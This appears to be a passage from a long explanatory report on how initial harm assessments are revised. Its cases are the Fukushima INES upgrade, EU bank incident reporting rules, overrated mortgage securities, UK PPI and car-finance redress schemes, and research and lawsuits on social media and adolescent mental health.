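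An event's rating can rise as more people die from it. In one of the manual's worked examples, based on a real accident, two people took apart an abandoned radiotherapy machine for scrap. Neighbours and relatives came to see the glowing caesium inside, and for days nobody recognised their sickness as radiation poisoning. The amount of caesium was far too small for level 4 under the release rule. But a single death from radiation makes an event at least level 4, and more than three deaths make it level 5. Four people died, so the accident was level 5. A rater who assessed it after the third death would have had to raise the rating after the fourth.

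### Fukushima's rise from level 4 to level 7

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was responsible for provisional ratings. An expert subcommittee would set the final rating after investigators had established the causes and confirmed measures to prevent a repeat. The IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011) records three provisional ratings for the damaged reactors in a month.

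| Date in 2011 | Provisional rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Level 4 for Unit 1 | Abnormal radiation at the edge of the site |
| 18 March | Level 5 for each of Units 1, 2 and 3 | Damage to the reactor cores |
| 12 April | Level 7 for the three units together | Estimated total release into the air |

The level 5 rating rested on incomplete information. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency's *INES Ratings on the Events in Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS and Fukushima Dai-ni* (2011) marked the criterion for people and the environment "TBD", to be determined. Core damage alone cannot raise a rating above 5, so 5 was the minimum for an accident whose release nobody had yet estimated. The regulator's announcement called the rating temporary and printed the 5 in brackets, but did not say that 5 was a minimum.

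By 12 April there were two estimates of the release. NISA based its estimate on an analysis of the state of the reactors. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate government body, inferred its estimate by comparing radiation measurements with a simulation of how the material spread through the air. *INES Rating on the Events* (2011), published by NISA's parent ministry, METI, converted both estimates to iodine-131 and compared them with the 1986 Chernobyl accident. INES is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale. The figures below are in terabecquerels (TBq).

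| | Iodine-131 | Caesium-137 | Caesium-137 × 40 | Total, as iodine-131 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NISA | 130,000 | 6,100 | 240,000 | 370,000 |
| Nuclear Safety Commission | 150,000 | 12,000 | 480,000 | 630,000 |
| Chernobyl | 1,800,000 | 85,000 | 3,400,000 | 5,200,000 |

Level 7 requires a release equivalent to "more than several tens of thousands" of terabecquerels (TBq) of iodine-131. The lower estimate of the release was seven times the suggested boundary of 50,000 TBq, and the iodine alone exceeded that boundary. The upgrade did not depend on combining the three reactors into one event, because they released at least 120,000 TBq each on average, so at least one would have reached level 7 by itself. Chernobyl released between eight and 14 times as much but has the same rating because the scale stops at 7.

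### Was the upgrade too late?

The jump to level 7 followed new data about the release, not a change in conditions at the plant, according to Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011). A commentary published by the Hiroshima Peace Media Center argued that the government should have acted sooner. It cited reports that members of the Nuclear Safety Commission had told Yukio Edano, the government's chief spokesman, in late March that the accident was a level 7.

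On 12 April the Nuclear Safety Commission wrote, in an appendix to its *Provisions for a Deliberate Evacuation Area and an Evacuation-Prepared Area* (2011), that a precise estimate was still difficult. That is some defence of the delay, but the rating did not require precision. An estimate of 370,000 TBq could be seven times too high and still justify level 7. If the commission's members did have comparable figures in late March, uncertainty was a weak reason to keep the rating at 5.

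It is harder to show that the late rating delayed protection. On 10 April the commission advised evacuating places more than 20 kilometres from the plant if their residents could receive 20 millisieverts of radiation within a year. The government announced the new evacuation areas the next day, before NISA changed the rating. The commission's advice did not depend on the INES rating, because it used projected doses and a threshold taken from the range international bodies recommend for emergencies, 20 to 100 millisieverts a year. The rating mattered more to people outside those areas, who had to judge the danger for themselves.

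Plant operators can also withhold facts needed to rate an accident. According to the South China Morning Post's *Ex-utility chief blamed for delayed mention of 'meltdown' in Fukushima incident*, investigators appointed by the operator, TEPCO, found that its president had told staff to avoid the word "meltdown". The instruction delayed disclosure of the state of three reactors. It probably had little effect on the increase in the rating to level 7, since even a confirmed meltdown would have supported only level 5 without an estimate of the radioactive release.

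The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) gives advice on rating an accident while it is still developing. It concludes that Fukushima could have been anywhere from Level 3 to Level 7 in the first days. It suggests that officials in such cases say "at least Level 3", and later "at least Level 5" once they know that a core has melted. They should also explain whether each revision was made because the accident got worse, new information arrived, or analysts corrected an earlier estimate. The guidance warns that frequent changes can make officials appear to have lost control. A minimum rating reduces that risk because it remains true if the rating rises. But the range from Level 3 to Level 7 covers a ten-thousandfold difference in severity, so "at least Level 3" gives residents little help in deciding what to do.

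### Banks and computer failures

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to make the first judgement of whether their own computer failures and cyberattacks are "major". The criteria include the number of clients affected, the length of the disruption, the countries involved, lost data and the cost. Small failures that keep recurring can together count as one major incident.

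If the incident is major, the firm owes its supervisor three reports, whose deadlines are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025):

1. **An initial notification** within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.
2. **An intermediate report** within 72 hours of the initial notification, even if nothing has changed. The firm must update this report without undue delay, including when normal service returns.
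3. **A final report** within a month of the latest intermediate report, with the root cause, the losses and the date on which the firm fixed the problem.

Suppose a bank discovers a payment failure at 9 a.m. on Monday and classifies it as major at 3 p.m. The initial notification is due by 7 p.m. If the bank sends it at 6 p.m., the intermediate report is due by 6 p.m. on Thursday. If payments resume on Friday, the bank sends an update and then has a month to file the final report.

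The regulation also allows for late recognition. If the bank thinks the failure is minor on Monday and discovers ten days later that it was major, the four hours start when it changes the classification. This lets a firm correct a mistake without already having breached the 24-hour deadline, but it also gives a slow or reluctant firm more time. The standard form provides a partial check because it records separately when the incident happened, when the firm detected it and when the firm classified it as major, so a supervisor can see how long each step took.

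Firms must give estimates if they lack exact figures, and state which figures are estimates. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025) requires them to correct earlier information in each later report. It allows a firm to change an incident from major to non-major only if the firm concludes that the incident "at no time fulfilled" the criteria. Suppose a bank reports 300,000 customers locked out of their accounts, enough to make the incident major, and later finds that the true figure was 3,000 and a faulty counter had inflated it. If no other criterion applied, the bank can downgrade the incident. If the original count was correct, the incident remains major even if the bank restored access quickly and compensated everyone.

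The rule distinguishes an error in the first rating from a successful repair. Without it, a firm that handled a crisis well could remove the crisis from the statistics. The reporting schedule is less useful for slow harm because it ends with the final report, and neither regulation sets a date for checking a year later whether criminals have used stolen customer data.

### What the three systems share, and where they fail

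In all three systems, a named organisation makes the first judgement using written criteria. Drug companies and banks are legally required to send updates, whereas the IAEA can only encourage its members to do so. Much like banking law, the EU's AI Act lets a company follow an incomplete first report with a full one.

| | First judgement | What prompts a revision | What the revision leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
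| Drugs (US) | The FDA, at approval | Adverse-event reports, follow-up reports and new trials | A new warning or a withdrawal |
| Nuclear accidents | The country where the accident happens | New evidence on releases, doses or damage | A public explanation; governments decide on evacuation separately |
| Bank computer failures (EU) | The firm itself | Scheduled reports and corrected figures | Possible action by the supervisor, or a downgrade |

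Under-reporting is best documented for drugs. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94 per cent of adverse reactions went unreported. In banking, the firm that decides whether an incident is major may also face action over it. Wei and Heim note that regulators may avoid asking for reports if they expect a large number to damage their own reputation. In US aviation, NASA runs a confidential reporting scheme partly because it does not regulate airlines.

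Upgrades were slow even where the evidence already existed. The heart findings took about two years to reach the Vioxx label, and Fukushima remained at level 5 for 25 days. In both cases the people responsible kept the existing judgement while they waited for better evidence. A deadline for reconsidering the rating would have forced a decision in the meantime. The banking rules come closest to setting such a deadline, since they require the intermediate report even if nothing has changed.

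None of the systems copes well with a harm that has no distinctive pattern pointing to its cause. Nuclear regulators can rate a release before anyone falls ill because they know how to measure radiation and roughly what it does to people. The FDA had no equivalent measurement for Vioxx. The drug's victims had ordinary heart attacks, so the FDA needed a comparison group to see that there were more of them than expected. Bank supervisors learn of a failure when services stop, data disappear or losses mount. A lending program that runs smoothly but wrongly rejects one good applicant in 50 would probably produce none of those signs, so there would be no report to revise.

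## Financial products judged harmful years after sale, 1990s to 2026

A financial product can also do harm while working as its seller intended, if the customer pays too much or takes a risk that somebody has understated. American banks sold mortgage-backed securities with credit ratings that were far too high. British banks sold payment protection insurance (PPI), meant to cover a borrower's repayments during illness or unemployment, to many people who could never have claimed on it. British car dealers took commissions from lenders without properly telling the customers whose loans they arranged.

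| Product | Sold | First warning | Recognition of the harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mortgage securities | Mainly 2000 to 2007 | Rating agency staff emails, 2006 | Mass downgrades from July 2007 | A reform law in 2010 and later settlements |
| UK payment protection insurance | From the 1990s | Citizens Advice complaint, 2005 | New complaint rules in 2010, upheld in court in 2011 | About £38 billion repaid |
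| UK car finance commissions | 2007 to 2024 (years the redress scheme covers) | Regulator's review, 2017 | Regulator's findings in 2019, ban in 2021 | Redress scheme of 2026, partly suspended |

### How risky home loans earned top ratings

A mortgage-backed security gives investors a share of the repayments on thousands of home loans. Banks divided each pool of loans into slices, or tranches. The top slice was paid first, and the lower slices took the first losses. Suppose a pool holds $100 million of loans and the top slice is $80 million. If borrowers who owe $30 million default and selling their homes recovers half of that, the pool loses $15 million, which the lower slices absorb in full. A rating agency could therefore give the top slice its highest grade, triple-A, even though the loans were risky. In a typical deal based on such loans, 80 to 95 per cent of the securities had a triple-A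 rating.

The lower slices were harder to sell, so banks packaged them into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), as the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a US government inquiry, described. A CDO pooled lower slices from many deals and divided the pool into new slices, with the top one rated triple-A. Suppose a CDO holds 100 lower slices, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing, and its top slice loses money only if more than 20 fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is about one in 50 million. If the slices can only fail together, because a nationwide fall in house prices would hit them all, the chance is one in 20. The top rating therefore depended on an assumption about how closely the failures were linked, and the agencies had little experience of a nationwide fall to base it on.

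Moody's, a major credit rating agency, rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. Defaults rose sharply from 2006. Banker & Tradesman's *Panel credit raters triggered financial crisis* reports that emails from 2006 and early 2007 show agency employees knew the housing market was in trouble. According to the US Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the mass downgrades came in July 2007, when Moody's and its rival S&P cut the ratings of hundreds of securities within days. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs.

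Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report. That figure does not measure losses, since a downgraded security may still pay out in full. The commission also recorded that all eight mortgage CDOs run by Maxim Group failed or fell to junk status, including the parts originally rated triple-A.

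The downgrades came too late to warn anyone who had bought in 2006, after rising defaults had already made the securities worth less than their ratings implied. Many funds are allowed to hold only "investment-grade" assets, those above a minimum rating, so losing that status triggered sales that pushed prices down further. At Fukushima, by contrast, the government ordered evacuations without waiting for the nuclear rating. An agency that expects a downgrade to cause a rush of selling has a reason to delay it. It also has a commercial reason, because the companies that create the securities pay for the ratings. Congress passed reforms in 2010, and S&P and Moody's later paid about $2.2 billion between them to settle government claims over their ratings.

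### Payment protection insurance

British lenders sold payment protection insurance (PPI) alongside loans and credit cards. They often added the full premium to the loan at the start and charged interest on it. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) took over regulation of insurance sales in January 2005. That September, the charity Citizens Advice made a "super-complaint" about PPI to the Office of Fair Trading (OFT). The authorities must respond to super-complaints from approved consumer groups.

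Individual complaints rose quickly from 2006. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, upheld 89 per cent of the PPI complaints it received in the year to March 2009, according to Ouseley's judgment in *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority* (2011). The ombudsman's chairman had told the FSA in July 2008 that the customers who complained were a "tiny fraction" of those entitled to compensation. He wrote that less confident customers might never complain, so waiting for individual complaints was the wrong way to deal with a systemic problem.

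In August 2010 the FSA published new rules on handling PPI complaints. If a sale had been substantially flawed, for instance because the seller had not made clear that the insurance was optional, the firm should assume the customer would not have bought the policy, unless there was evidence to the contrary. Customers therefore did not have to prove what they would have done years earlier. The FSA also told firms to look for common causes of complaints and to consider compensating affected customers who had not complained. The British Bankers' Association challenged the rules in the High Court, lost on every ground in April 2011 and chose not to appeal.

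Estimates of the harm changed over time, as did the first judgement of the product. Fountain Court's *FSA wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis selling* (2011) put the expected cost of the FSA's measures at £1.1 billion to £3.2 billion. Firms eventually repaid about £38 billion, about twelve times the higher figure. The comparison is not exact, because a second ground for complaint emerged later. In 2014 the Supreme Court found that a lender had treated Susan Plevin unfairly by not telling her that about 72 per cent of her PPI premium went on commission. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which had replaced the FSA in 2013, allowed complaints about such commissions and set 29 August 2019 as the last day for most PPI complaints.

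### Car finance commissions

British car dealers often arrange the customer's loan, and the lender pays them a commission. Under a discretionary commission arrangement, the dealer could set or adjust the interest rate, and the commission depended on that rate, so the dealer had a reason to charge a higher one. Such arrangements applied to about 61 per cent of car finance agreements between April 2007 and January 2021, according to the FCA's *Respondent's Grounds of Response* (2026).

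The FCA announced a review of the market in April 2017. In March 2019 it reported that commissions might be harming customers on a "potentially significant scale", and in January 2021 it banned discretionary commissions. The ban protected new borrowers but did not compensate earlier ones. By June 2023 lenders had dealt with 30,000 complaints about past commissions and rejected 99 per cent of them, so a count of upheld complaints would have shown almost no harm.

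In January 2024 the ombudsman published two decisions in favour of borrowers, and the FCA began to examine past sales by lenders with about two-thirds of the market. A High Court judge upheld one of the decisions that December. In August 2025 the Supreme Court ruled on three linked cases. City AM's *FCA 'worked backwards' to justify motor finance redress, say lenders* reports that the court rejected the argument that hidden commissions were automatically unlawful but found that one customer's loan had created an "unfair relationship". The commission on the loan to that customer, Marcus Johnson, was about a quarter of the sum he had borrowed. The unfair-relationship test comes from section 140A of the Consumer Credit Act, the provision Plevin had relied on.

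### Six years from the event, or three from knowledge

Borrowers who learn of a commission long after signing may still be able to complain. The ombudsman can normally consider a complaint made within six years of the event or within three years of when the customer knew, or should reasonably have known, that there was cause to complain, whichever is later. The three-year limit is a discovery rule, similar to those in injury law, because it runs from when the harm becomes knowable.

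Suppose a woman borrows £12,000 for a car on 1 June 2012 and repays it over four years. The dealer could have charged 0.5 per cent interest a month but sets the rate at 0.75 per cent to earn a larger commission. She pays about £17 a month extra, or roughly £800 in all, and cannot tell why from her paperwork. On 1 February 2024, after reading about the FCA's review, she asks the lender and learns how the commission worked. She complains on 1 March 2025.

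| Start of the clock | Deadline | Is a complaint on 1 March 2025 in time? |
|---|---|---|
| The loan, 1 June 2012 (six years) | 1 June 2018 | No |
| She learns of the commission, 1 February 2024 (three years) | 1 February 2027 | Yes |
| If she should have known by 1 February 2021 (three years) | 1 February 2024 | No |

Her complaint is within the time limit only because of the three-year rule, and the lender's best reply would be that publicity about the 2021 ban should have alerted her. She could reasonably answer that even if she had read that some dealers had earned more by raising interest rates, she would not have known that her dealer was one of them.

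### A redress scheme for a whole sector

Deciding such disputes one at a time is slow, and it leaves out everyone who never complains. Section 404 of the Financial Services and Markets Act lets the FCA order a whole sector to review past sales and compensate customers. The FCA must first conclude that:

- there may have been a widespread or regular failure to follow the rules;
- customers have lost money, or may do so, in a way for which a court would grant a remedy;
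- a scheme is desirable, given the other ways in which customers could obtain redress.

The FSA could not have based a scheme for PPI on its general principles alone, because a scheme requires a court remedy and, as Mr Justice Ouseley noted, customers could not sue for a breach of those principles. Car finance customers can sue over an unfair relationship under section 140A.

The FCA confirmed its car finance scheme on 30 March 2026. It is legally two schemes, one for agreements from 6 April 2007 to 31 March 2014 and the other for those from 1 April 2014 to 1 November 2024. The FCA's *Motor finance redress scheme* (2026) put the number of eligible agreements at 12.1 million. The FCA expected lenders to pay £7.5 billion in compensation if three-quarters of those entitled took part, and expected the total cost to firms to reach £9.1 billion. The average payment would be about £830 per agreement,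 according to Financial Reporter's *Tightened eligibility but higher payouts*. The FCA estimated that lenders would spend £6 billion more without a scheme, because they would have to handle complaints through the ombudsman and the courts.

Most of that money is on hold. Three lenders and a consumer group, Consumer Voice, challenged the scheme, and in July 2026 the Upper Tribunal suspended parts of it. Lenders do not have to calculate or pay compensation under the scheme until the case ends, according to the FCA's *Millions of car finance customers to get payouts this year* (2026). The tribunal will hear the case from 16 February to 3 March 2027.

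On 26 November the FCA admitted that it had miscategorised some loans when calculating the interest-rate adjustment it uses to estimate customers' losses. *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors* (Wraight, 2026) reports an average effect of under £10 per agreement. The adjustment for loans since April 2014 is 17 per cent, and the FCA expects any correction to be smaller than one percentage point. It has nevertheless asked Barclays to pause settlement offers and told lenders to plan for the possibility that there will be no scheme.

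### Old sales and new standards

In both British cases, the industry objected that it was being judged by standards introduced after the sales. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported the BBA's argument that the 2010 PPI rules were stricter than those in force when banks sold the policies. Karen Brown, a lawyer at Addleshaw Goddard, criticised the court's ruling on similar grounds in *Precedent set for how 'priciples-based' regulation*, writing that the FSA had succeeded in applying high-level principles retrospectively.

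Ouseley replied that the principles had applied to insurance sales since 2005. They required firms to treat customers fairly and give them clear information that was not misleading. Detailed rules applied those duties to particular situations without replacing them. The FSA's best example was the sale of PPI to someone the firm knew could never claim, which no detailed rule prevented. A bank could not plausibly say in 2010 that it had thought such a sale acceptable in 2006.

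The objection is stronger in less obvious cases. Ouseley accepted that the FSA's 2010 guidance went further than the detailed rules in at least one respect, by expecting sellers to tell customers orally that they might not receive a proportionate refund if they repaid early. A firm could have followed every detailed rule and still owed compensation. He considered this lawful, and he was probably right that detailed rules alone would leave gaps for sellers to exploit. But a firm can't easily predict from a general duty what a regulator will later decide it required.

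The car finance scheme covers the period from 6 April 2007, the day the unfair-relationship test came into force, so it does not apply to any time before the duty existed. In 2010 and 2011 the OFT published guidance on how lenders paid credit brokers. A lender in 2008 therefore had a broad legal test but little guidance on what it meant for commissions. It could fairly say that the standard became clearer later, though that argument was much weaker by 2015.

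Mercedes-Benz Financial Services (2026) argues more narrowly that the FCA has no power to include loans made before April 2014, when it began regulating lenders, which the OFT had licensed until then. If the tribunal agrees, the scheme would exclude borrowers with those earlier loans. That would not make the loans any fairer, and some of these borrowers could still complain or sue.

Its objection about time limits is stronger. A court claim over an unfair relationship normally expires six years after the credit relationship ends, unless the lender deliberately concealed a relevant fact. In court, the borrower must prove the concealment, but the scheme presumes it if the lender failed to disclose the commission clearly, unless the lender shows otherwise. The FCA chose this approach because it found poor disclosure across the market, and few customers could prove what a lender had hidden from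 them years ago. But a lender may also have disclosed too little through carelessness rather than deliberate concealment.

The point could be decisive for the woman with the 2012 loan. She finished repaying in June 2016, so the ordinary court deadline passed in June 2022 and she can join the scheme only if the lender concealed the commission. If the tribunal requires borrowers to prove concealment, she may have to rely on her 2025 complaint and persuade the ombudsman that she could not reasonably have known sooner.

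## Social media and young people's mental health, 2012 to 2026

A depressed teenager has no record of what an app did to her, whereas a borrower who paid too much for a car loan can point to the interest rate and the dealer's commission. Depression was also common long before social media. Researchers have therefore looked for the harm in surveys, experiments and the companies' own data. They still disagree about how large it is, but governments and courts have already begun to act.

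### Early optimism and a rise in distress

Early research on social networks was often favourable. In *The Benefits of Facebook "Friends"* (2007), Ellison, Steinfield and Lampe surveyed 286 students at Michigan State University. Heavier Facebook users reported wider social connections, and the link was stronger among students with low self-esteem. In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics told doctors that social media could help teenagers communicate and learn, but also warned of "Facebook depression".

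Facebook, now called Meta, bought the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012. That year 37 per cent of American teenagers had a smartphone, according to the Pew Research Center, and by 2018, 95 per cent did. Teenagers' mental health worsened over much the same period. In the CDC's national school survey, the share of girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36 per cent in 2011 to 57 per cent in 2021. Among boys it rose from 21 to 29 per cent.

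The timing is suggestive but weak evidence of cause. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's ruling against Meta, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), notes that major depressive episodes among young Americans rose fairly steadily from 2009, when few teenagers had smartphones. Better detection may explain part of the rise. Corredor-Waldron and Currie examined hospital records in New Jersey and traced much of the increase in suicide-related visits to new screening advice in 2011 and a later change in diagnostic codes. Neither would explain a rise in deaths, however, and New Mexico's adolescent suicide rate was 31 per cent higher in 2019 to 2023 than in 2009 to 2013.

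### Facebook's leaked research

In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published internal Facebook research that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls," one slide read. The figure covered only girls who already had such issues. According to another slide, 13 per cent of British and 6 per cent of American teenage users who had suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram.

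Facebook replied that the slides covered 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety. For all but body image, more of the girls with the problem said that Instagram helped than said it made things worse. The company added that some of the research involved only 40 teenagers. These are fair objections to using the slides as proof that Instagram caused harm, because the teenagers were judging its effect on themselves. The slides are much better evidence of what the company knew. Its own staff had identified a group of girls who might be at risk, and the public found out through a leak.

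More of Meta's internal research came out in the lawsuits that followed. Court filings unsealed in November 2025 described a 2020 experiment, Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the results and says the method was flawed. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court quotes a presentation from August 2022 in which 18.3 per cent of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use and 7.4 per cent used the app at hours that probably cut into their sleep. A drug company must report serious reactions to the FDA, but Meta had no similar duty to report any of these findings to a regulator.

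### A small correlation and many serious cases

The best-known sceptical paper is Orben and Przybylski's *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), which used three large surveys of 355,358 British and American adolescents. Because the result can depend on how researchers define well-being and technology use, Orben and Przybylski ran the analysis thousands of times with different reasonable definitions. Technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being. Eating potatoes regularly had almost as negative an association with well-being, and wearing glasses had a more negative one.

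Twenge, Haidt and colleagues replied in 2020 that this average mixed boys with girls and social media with television. A 2018 study by Kelly and colleagues had looked at 10,904 fourteen-year-olds from one of the same surveys. Girls who used social media for at least five hours a day had depressive symptom scores 50 per cent higher than those who used it for one to three hours, and for boys the difference was 35 per cent.

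The 0.4 per cent also sounds smaller than it is. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Suppose half of all teenagers are heavier users, well-being follows a bell curve, and the worst-off tenth are ill. Then about 11.1 per cent of the heavier users are ill, compared with 8.9 per cent of the lighter users, a difference of 22,000 teenagers per million. If heavier use caused the whole difference, it would account for about 11 per cent of all cases.

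A correlation between social media use and depression in teenagers cannot show that social media caused the depression. Depression may lead teenagers to spend more time online, and a difficult home can lead to both.

### Evidence about cause

Facebook's early history provides a better test. It opened to Harvard students in February 2004 and then to other colleges in stages until September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used access dates for 775 colleges and a long-running student health survey to compare changes in mental health at colleges that had just gained access with those at colleges still waiting. Access to Facebook worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 of a standard deviation, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Severe depression rose by about 7 per cent and anxiety disorders by about 20 per cent.

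This design largely removes the problem of depressed people choosing to go online, because students did not choose when Facebook reached their college. But the result is hard to apply to a 13-year-old with Instagram on her phone, because the students were adults who mostly used computers to visit a website that had no endless video feed.

Several researchers have paid people to leave a platform. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,660 American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks or keep using them. Those who deactivated reported well-being 0.09 standard deviations higher. A larger experiment by Allcott and colleagues, published in 2025, covered about 35,000 users before the 2020 US election. Compared with one week away, six weeks away improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook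 users and 0.04 for Instagram users. The Instagram benefit seemed to come mainly from women under 25.

People in experiments on quitting social media know that they have quit, and may report the improvement they expect. Pooling the studies has not settled whether quitting helps. Ferguson (2024) combined 27 experiments and found an average effect statistically no different from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that the analysis mixed breaks of a day or two, when people may miss the app, with breaks of several weeks, which tended to help.

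Two recent studies tested whether a child who used social media more than usual in one year had more symptoms the next. Nagata and colleagues (2025) tracked 11,876 American children from the age of nine or ten and found a small increase in symptoms after heavier use, but no increase in use after more symptoms. Cheng and colleagues (2025) followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 in Greater Manchester for three school years and found no increase in symptoms after heavier use in boys or girls. Both teams relied on the children's own reports of their use.

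### The scientific dispute

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that the harm is large. His best argument is that social media changes the life of a whole group, including those who stay off it. A girl who quits Instagram while her friends remain loses touch with them and does not get back the social life of 2010. An experiment that compares her with those friends would miss any harm they share, which was also the flaw in Kehoe's comparison of lead workers. Braghieri and colleagues found harm in a study that partly avoided this problem because whole colleges gained access at once.

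The sceptics' best argument is that an effect large enough to drive an international crisis should be easy to find, but it has been hard to find. Vuorre and Przybylski (2023) compared Facebook's spread in 72 countries with surveys of nearly a million people and found no sign that well-being fell as more people joined. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the research in 2023 and concluded that it did not show social media changing adolescent health across the population. The committee's report also listed other suggested causes of the decline, including gun violence, poverty and isolation.

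The evidence suggests that heavy social media use does a small amount of harm on average, with stronger signs of harm in girls and young women. It does not show that social media caused most of the rise in distress. The sceptics' evidence is weakest for the youngest users because the 72-country surveys and the largest experiments mostly covered adults.

A small average effect is also compatible with serious harm to some users. Suppose that leaving Instagram would improve the mental health of one teenager in 20 by a full standard deviation and do nothing for the other 19. The average improvement would be 0.05 of a standard deviation, about what Allcott and colleagues measured in 2025. Among ten million teenage users, half a million would be suffering serious harm. A trivial effect on every user would produce the same average, so researchers have to look at how individuals differ. Beyens and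 colleagues (2020) did this by questioning 63 Dutch adolescents six times a day for a week. After browsing social media, 46 per cent tended to feel better, 10 per cent felt worse and the rest felt no different. The study measured passing moods in a tiny sample, but it suggests that an average can combine opposite effects.

### The Surgeon General's advisory and Australia's age limit

In May 2023 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, issued an advisory on social media and young people. Up to 95 per cent of those aged 13 to 17 used social media, and more than a third did so "almost constantly". Murthy acknowledged benefits as well as risks, and wrote that there was not yet enough evidence to conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children. This reversed the burden of proof that Kehoe had proposed for leaded petrol. A second advisory, in 2026, covered screens in general. According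 to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court, the second advisory listed infinite scrolling, autoplay and algorithmic feeds as features that make harm more likely.

Australia went further than a non-binding advisory in November 2024, when its parliament set a minimum age of 16 for accounts on major platforms. The law took effect on 10 December 2025. Companies face fines of up to A$49.5 million if they fail to take reasonable steps to stop younger children from having accounts, but children and parents face no penalty. The government had planned to exempt YouTube but dropped the exemption in July 2025.

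More than 140 academics and child-welfare specialists had opposed the limit as too blunt, partly because it removes the benefits along with the risks. Supporters could answer with Haidt's argument that a child loses less by staying off an app if her friends have to stay off it too. A nationwide limit tests that claim more directly than paying individuals to quit, but it leaves no Australian children of the same age under the old rules for comparison.

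### The Los Angeles verdict

American courts took up the question of cause in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Who decided | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | New Mexico jury | Did Meta mislead the public about the risks of its apps? | $375 million penalty |
| 25 March | Los Angeles jury | Did negligence by Meta and YouTube play a substantial part in harming one woman? | $6 million in damages |
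| 6 August | New Mexico judge | Did Meta substantially contribute to a public nuisance across the state? | $567 million fund and changes to the apps |
| 26 August | Nobody, because Meta settled during the trial | Did Meta break state and federal law? | Up to about $17 billion and changes to the apps |

The plaintiff in Los Angeles, known as K.G.M. or Kaley, was 20. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram a few years later, and said that compulsive use had worsened her depression and her distress about her body. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, reported the jury's findings. The jurors had to decide, for each company:

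- whether its negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm;
- whether it knew that its platform's design or operation was dangerous, or likely to be, when a minor used it;
- whether it had failed to give adequate warning of that danger;
- whether it had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, which is the condition for punitive damages.

The jurors answered yes each time. The same two consistently disagreed with the other ten on whether the companies were liable, but California requires only nine of the 12 jurors to agree on each claim. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and recommended $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube, so their shares of the total were $4.2 million and $1.8 million.

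The companies argued that K.G.M.'s problems came from elsewhere. Her medical records described emotional and physical abuse at home, and her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). YouTube added that she had watched its endless short-video feed for about a minute a day on average. But she only had to show that the apps had contributed substantially to her problems, not that they had created them or were the main cause.

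The jurors also had to separate the effects of a platform's design from those of its content, which researchers almost never do. Section 230, a federal law of 1996, protects companies from liability for what their users post, so the judge told jurors to ignore the content K.G.M. had seen and consider only the design, such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. Most studies measure time on a platform, so they offered little direct help. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) noted that social media addiction has no agreed definition.

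The verdict therefore settles a dispute about one person, unless a higher court overturns it. It is compatible with either side of the scientific debate, because Instagram could have harmed K.G.M. badly even if it does not affect the average teenager, and a real average effect would not prove that it harmed her. The case was a bellwether, a test case meant to guide about 2,000 similar lawsuits. If several juries reach the same result, the companies will have reason to settle, but the verdicts would not show how common the harm is, because the plaintiffs are not a random sample of young users.

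### New Mexico, from 75,000 violations to a statewide finding

New Mexico accused Meta of breaking a consumer protection law by misleading people about the risks of its apps, including sexual exploitation. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 who had used the apps because Meta had not properly informed them, or who would have stayed away if it had. The jury settled on 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. Instagram had an average of about 180,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state. The 75,000 are young people who lacked information, and the jury did not find that each of them became ill.

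In May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second phase of the case, on harm across the population, without a jury. On 6 August he ruled that Meta's platforms were a substantial contributing cause of a youth mental health crisis in the state. The state's main statistical witness, Zachary Ward, had analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico pupils together with published studies. He estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health problem they would not have had without social media. These children made up 21 per cent of those with such a problem. The problems ranged from disordered eating to sleeping less than eight hours a night.

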